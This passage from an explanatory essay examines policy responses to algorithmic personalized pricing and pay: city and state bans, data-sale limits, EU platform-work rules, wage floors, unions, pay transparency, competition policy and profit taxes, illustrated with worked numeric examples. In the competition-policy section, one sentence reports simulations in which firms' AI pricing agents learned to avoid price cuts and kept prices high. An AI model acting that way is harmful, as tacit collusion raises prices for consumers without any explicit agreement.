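Opponents mostly say the bans are too broad. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, told the council that the bill's definition would cover everyday discounts that make products more affordable. The California Retailers Association says it also opposes using personal data to charge people unfairly high prices, but that lawmakers shouldn't endanger discounts that customers have chosen to use. Julie Menin, the council speaker who sponsored the bill, says it won't affect discounts. The bill does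 exempt some discounts, but it would still affect one that an algorithm chooses for a particular person based on their browsing history.

Both sides claim to be defending small businesses. DCWP, the city agency that would enforce the ban, argues that small shops can't afford to collect as much data as large companies or to buy pricing systems. An Uber spokesperson told Kim that the ban would hurt small restaurants, which can use Uber Eats to send people discounts based on their searches and past orders. Both arguments could be right. Rhodes and Zhou found that consumers can do worst when only some firms can personalize prices, which supports the agency's concern. But a platform that lets small restaurants use its data could reduce the gap between them and national chains.

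The main economic objection to banning personalized prices is that a ban can raise prices in competitive markets. In the Thisse and Vives model, banning both firms from personalizing prices would double the average price. A ban is more likely to help where a seller has little competition, where many people don't buy at the uniform price, or where only one firm has good data.

By this reasoning, groceries are a poor first target for a ban, because almost everyone buys them and many areas have several stores. Yet Maryland's ban, the first state law of its kind when it passed in April 2026, covers only grocery stores. Lawmakers may have chosen groceries because high food prices worry voters, or because overcharging for food does more harm than overcharging for most other things. The theoretical case against the ban is also weaker if a large chain knows far more about its customers than a nearby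 competitor does.

### Other states and cities

On July 23, 2026, New Jersey's governor signed a ban on surveillance pricing that ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) calls one of the strongest in the country. Connecticut also has a ban, and Seattle passed one in October. New York State's legislature approved a ban in June but left digital price tags legal (Campbell (2026), *NY lawmakers vote to ban 'surveillance pricing,' but digital price tags survive*). These tags let a store change a price quickly, but everyone at the shelf sees the same price. In mid-November New York's bill was still waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, and Smalley reports that its supporters feared she would weaken it.

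California came close to passing a ban. Both houses of the legislature passed AB 2564, but the first house missed the midnight deadline on August 31 to approve the final text. In *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*, Novak (2026) reports State Senator Catherine Blakespear's argument that companies offered coupons long before surveillance pricing and could continue to. She was concerned that they would use personal data to inflate a price and then discount it artificially, as the seller with the $10 list price does. The next legislative session begins on December 7, and it is unclear whether the bill will return.

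These laws could affect people elsewhere. A Consumer Reports analyst who worked on New York City's bill suggests that companies forced to change their pricing there may change it nationwide. Companies could instead keep personalizing prices wherever it is legal, particularly online, where software can apply different rules in each city.

### Limiting the data

Lawmakers can also restrict the data that firms use to estimate reservation prices. In 2026 California's legislature passed AB 1542, which would have banned companies from selling sensitive information about consumers, including their location, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Consumer Reports, *California governor vetoes bill banning the sale of sensitive consumer data*). He said a "categorical ban" went "a step too far" (Law360, *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*).

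Less data makes a seller's estimates less accurate, which helps buyers up to a point. The table shows what happens at the shop with the $8 cost as its estimate of a shopper's limit becomes less precise but still averages $20.

| Range the shop can predict | Most profitable price | Shop's average profit | Shopper's average surplus | Average loss from missed sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $19 to $21 | $19 | $11.00 | $1.00 | $0 |
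| $16 to $24 | $16 | $8.00 | $4.00 | $0 |
| $12 to $28 | $18 | $6.30 | $3.10 | $2.60 |

Moving from the first row to the second gives shoppers $3 more without reducing sales. With even less information, the shop raises its price again and stops selling to people with low limits, so the average shopper is worse off than in the second row. Lawmakers would find it hard to choose the right amount of data because it differs by product.

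A ban on selling data also wouldn't stop a firm from using data it collected itself. A large retailer would keep its purchase histories, while a new competitor could no longer buy similar information. This could hurt consumers, who Rhodes and Zhou find do worst when only some firms have such data. A limit on how firms use data to set prices would avoid this problem if it applied to all data, but it would then be close to a ban on personalized pricing.

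People may have good reasons to restrict data sales even if the restrictions don't change prices. Location data can reveal a buyer's religion or medical condition, and a stalker or an abusive partner could misuse it.

### Rules on personalized pay

Laws on algorithms at work deal more often with discipline and dismissal than with pay. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed SB 7, California's first "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have made employers tell workers when software helped make decisions about their jobs. He objected that its notice requirements covered even harmless tools. On September 30, 2026, he signed a new version, SB 947. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), the bill proposed, among other things, to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers or to analyze their behavior. The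 California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill's definitions were too broad or vague for employers to comply.

Limits on behavioral analysis could make it harder for an employer to predict who would stay without a raise. But an employer may be able to satisfy a rule against relying "solely" on software by having a manager approve each decision. A manager with hundreds of recommendations to review may approve nearly all of them.

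A 2025 Colorado bill, HB25-1264, would have banned companies from using surveillance data to set individual prices or wages, but it failed. A law like this has to distinguish pay based on performance from pay based on what a worker would accept, even though the same software can set both.

The EU's Platform Work Directive relies on transparency and employment rights instead of a ban. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write it into national law. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems affect their earnings, including the price of individual jobs, and how workers' data and behavior influence the results. They may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, or collect data while the worker is off the job. A driver in the EU should therefore be able to find out whether refusing low offers affects later ones. Uber's drivers in the UK and US have had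 to guess.

The directive also requires countries to presume that platform workers are employees when the facts show that the platform controls their work. Employees usually have a right to a minimum wage, which limits personalized pay more directly than an explanation does. The main objection is that platforms might respond by setting fixed shifts or hiring fewer people. This could hurt workers such as Uber drivers, who get much of their surplus from choosing their own hours. Platforms could still let employees choose their hours, but if they had to pay drivers for time spent waiting for work, they would have less reason to let many wait at once.

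In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, adopted a convention on platform work. It binds only countries that ratify it, so its effect will depend on how many do and on their own laws.

### How a wage floor works

A ban on personalized pay has the same drawback as a ban on personalized prices. In the example with five workers, they would accept $10, $12, $14, $16 and $18 an hour, and each is worth $20 an hour to the employer. If the employer had been paying each worker the least they would accept, a ban would make it return to a uniform wage of $14. Workers as a group would gain $6 an hour, but two of the five would lose their jobs.

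A wage floor of $14 gives workers the same gain without anyone losing a job. The employer has to raise the $10 and $12 wages to $14, but it can still pay the other workers $14, $16 and $18. It makes a profit on all five workers, so it keeps them. The table compares this floor with a ban and with a higher floor.

| Rule | Employer's profit per hour | Worker surplus per hour | People hired |
|---|---|---|---|
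| Any personalized pay allowed | $30 | $0 | 5 |
| Personalized pay banned | $18 | $6 | 3 |
| $14 floor, personalized pay allowed | $24 | $6 | 5 |
| $18 floor, personalized pay allowed | $10 | $20 | 5 |
| $21 floor, personalized pay allowed | $0 | $0 | 0 |

A wage floor eliminates jobs when it exceeds what a worker adds to revenue. Suppose automation reduces that amount from $20 to $13 an hour. Without a floor, an employer that pays each worker the least they would accept would hire the workers who would accept $10 and $12, and would earn a total profit of $4 an hour. With a $14 floor, it would hire nobody. By the usual measure, those two workers lose nothing, because the employer was paying them only enough to make the job worth taking. If the employer had been less accurate and paid them a little more, they would lose that extra amount.

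The same risk arises when workers differ in productivity. If four of the five add $20 of value but the worker who would accept $10 adds only $13, a $14 floor means that worker loses the job, and it helps only the one who would accept $12. Governments have to set a floor without knowing exactly which workers add less than that amount, and AI could quickly change which workers those are.

If the employer pays a uniform wage, a wage floor can even create jobs. Without a floor, the employer pays $14 and hires three people, because attracting a fourth would mean raising everyone's pay. With an $18 floor, it has to pay each worker $18 however many it hires, so each extra worker adds $2 of profit and it hires all five.

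A minimum pay rule for platform workers needs to account for the time they spend waiting for work. If drivers earn $30 per hour on trips and are on trips 60% of the time, they earn $18 per hour overall. If longer waits reduce that share to 53%, they earn $15.90, although their pay per trip hasn't changed. Most of the fall in UK drivers' hourly pay after Uber introduced dynamic pricing came from longer waits, so a minimum rate per trip would have done little to prevent it.

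New York City's minimum pay for ride-hailing drivers, introduced in 2019, accounts for the time between trips by dividing the pay for each mile and minute by the share of time that drivers spend with a passenger. If that share is 60%, a target of $18 an hour requires pay of $30 per hour of trips. Uber and Lyft responded by locking some drivers out of their apps when demand was low. This kept the remaining drivers busier, but those locked out lost hours of work.

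### Union contracts

A union can do much of what a wage floor does and can adjust the floor to the employer. Most union contracts set pay by job and years of service, which leaves little room to pay one person less because software predicts she would accept it. If the five workers' union negotiated $18 an hour for everyone, the employer would still hire all five, and workers would get $20 of the $30 in gains. The union also provides the credible threat that Kline considers necessary, since an employer can more easily replace one person who refuses $10 an hour than all five.

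Contracts can also cover software. In Spain, the delivery company Just Eat agreed with two unions in 2021 to pay its couriers by the hour and to inform workers about algorithms that affect their working conditions. Hourly pay keeps the platform from testing a separate offer for each delivery.

Gig workers often can't bargain collectively because the law treats them as independent businesses, so agreeing among themselves to refuse low rates may break antitrust law. Massachusetts voters approved an exception for ride-hailing drivers in 2024, and California passed a similar law in 2025. Drivers first have to organize, which is difficult when they have no shared workplace and many stay for only a few months.

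A union that asks for too much pay can also reduce employment. At $21 an hour, the employer in the example would hire nobody. Union members may prefer a rate that helps people who already have jobs, even if it stops the employer from hiring more. Where an employer has little power over wages, customers are more likely to bear the cost of higher pay.

### Pay transparency

The EU's Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to write into national law by June 7, 2026, gives job applicants the right to know the starting pay or pay range. Employees can ask for the average pay of men and women who do the same work or work of equal value. The directive is mainly about equal pay between the sexes, but this information could also help workers notice and object to unusually low pay.

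Pay transparency can make an employer bargain harder with each worker, because a raise for one can mean raises for the others. If pay is secret, an employer with three workers on $14 can profitably hire a fourth for $16. If the three would find out and demand the same, the employer turns her away. The economists Zoë Cullen and Bobak Pakzad-Hurson found evidence of this in the US, where state laws that protected workers' right to discuss pay lowered wages by about 2%.

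Even if pay transparency lowers average pay, the people with the least information about pay may gain while better negotiators lose. Transparency works differently for gig workers, who need to know what others received for a similar job at the same moment. A worker could use an AI agent to make that comparison, but only if the platform published the data.

### Competition policy

Better alternatives can give people much more than a ban does, even when a firm knows their limits exactly. If the five buyers can choose a rival's version that each values at $2 less, together they keep $20 of the $30 in gains, compared with $6 under a ban with no rival. If a second employer values each of the five workers at $17, the workers together get a surplus of $16, compared with $6 under a ban or a $14 pay floor.

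Some rules try to create such alternatives. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest online platforms to let people transfer their data to other services. A shopper could use that right to give her purchase history to a competitor, which might then make her a better offer. The equivalent for workers is a limit on noncompete agreements, which stop employees from joining rival firms. California refuses to enforce most of them. The FTC tried to ban most of them nationwide in 2024, but a court blocked the rule and the agency stopped defending it in 2025.

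Competition policy is slow, and some markets have room for only one firm. Breaking up a platform could make it less useful, since passengers wait longer if drivers are spread over several apps. Even with more firms, prices could stay high if the firms' AI agents learn to avoid price cuts, as some did in the simulations by Bichler and colleagues. This could happen without any agreement that existing competition law clearly forbids.

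### Taxing the profits

A government could let firms personalize prices and tax the profits instead. A tax on profit doesn't change which prices are most profitable, so the seller with five buyers would still sell to everyone. If the government took 20% of the seller's $30 profit and gave it to the buyers, they would get $6, as much as under a ban. The seller would keep $24, compared with $18 under a ban.

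But the money would go to different people. Under a ban, the $10 buyer gains $4, the $8 buyer gains $2 and the others gain nothing. If the government divides $6 equally, each person gets $1.20, including the two who would go without the product under a ban. Redistribution is better for people with low reservation prices, who are often poorer. It can also share profits that a ban on personalized prices doesn't affect, such as those from setting a better uniform price or replacing workers with software.

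The US federal government taxes corporate profits at 21%. This tax would raise $6.30 from the perfectly discriminating seller and $3.78 from the same seller charging a uniform price, so the government already gets about a fifth of any extra profit from personalization. But the revenue goes into the general budget, so it may not reach the customers who paid more or the workers who earned less.

High taxes can also prevent useful investment. Suppose the seller must first spend $20 to develop the product, so perfect discrimination brings in $30 in revenue and leaves $10 in profit. A tax on the profit still leaves the seller a reason to go ahead, but a tax of more than a third on the revenue turns the project into a loss, and the five buyers never get the product.

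International companies can also move profits to countries with lower taxes. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories endorsed a minimum rate of 15% to limit this, but the United States has since negotiated exemptions for its own multinationals. Profit shifting is a particular problem if a few AI suppliers receive much of the surplus, because most countries would then be trying to tax profits that foreign companies earn from their consumers and workers.
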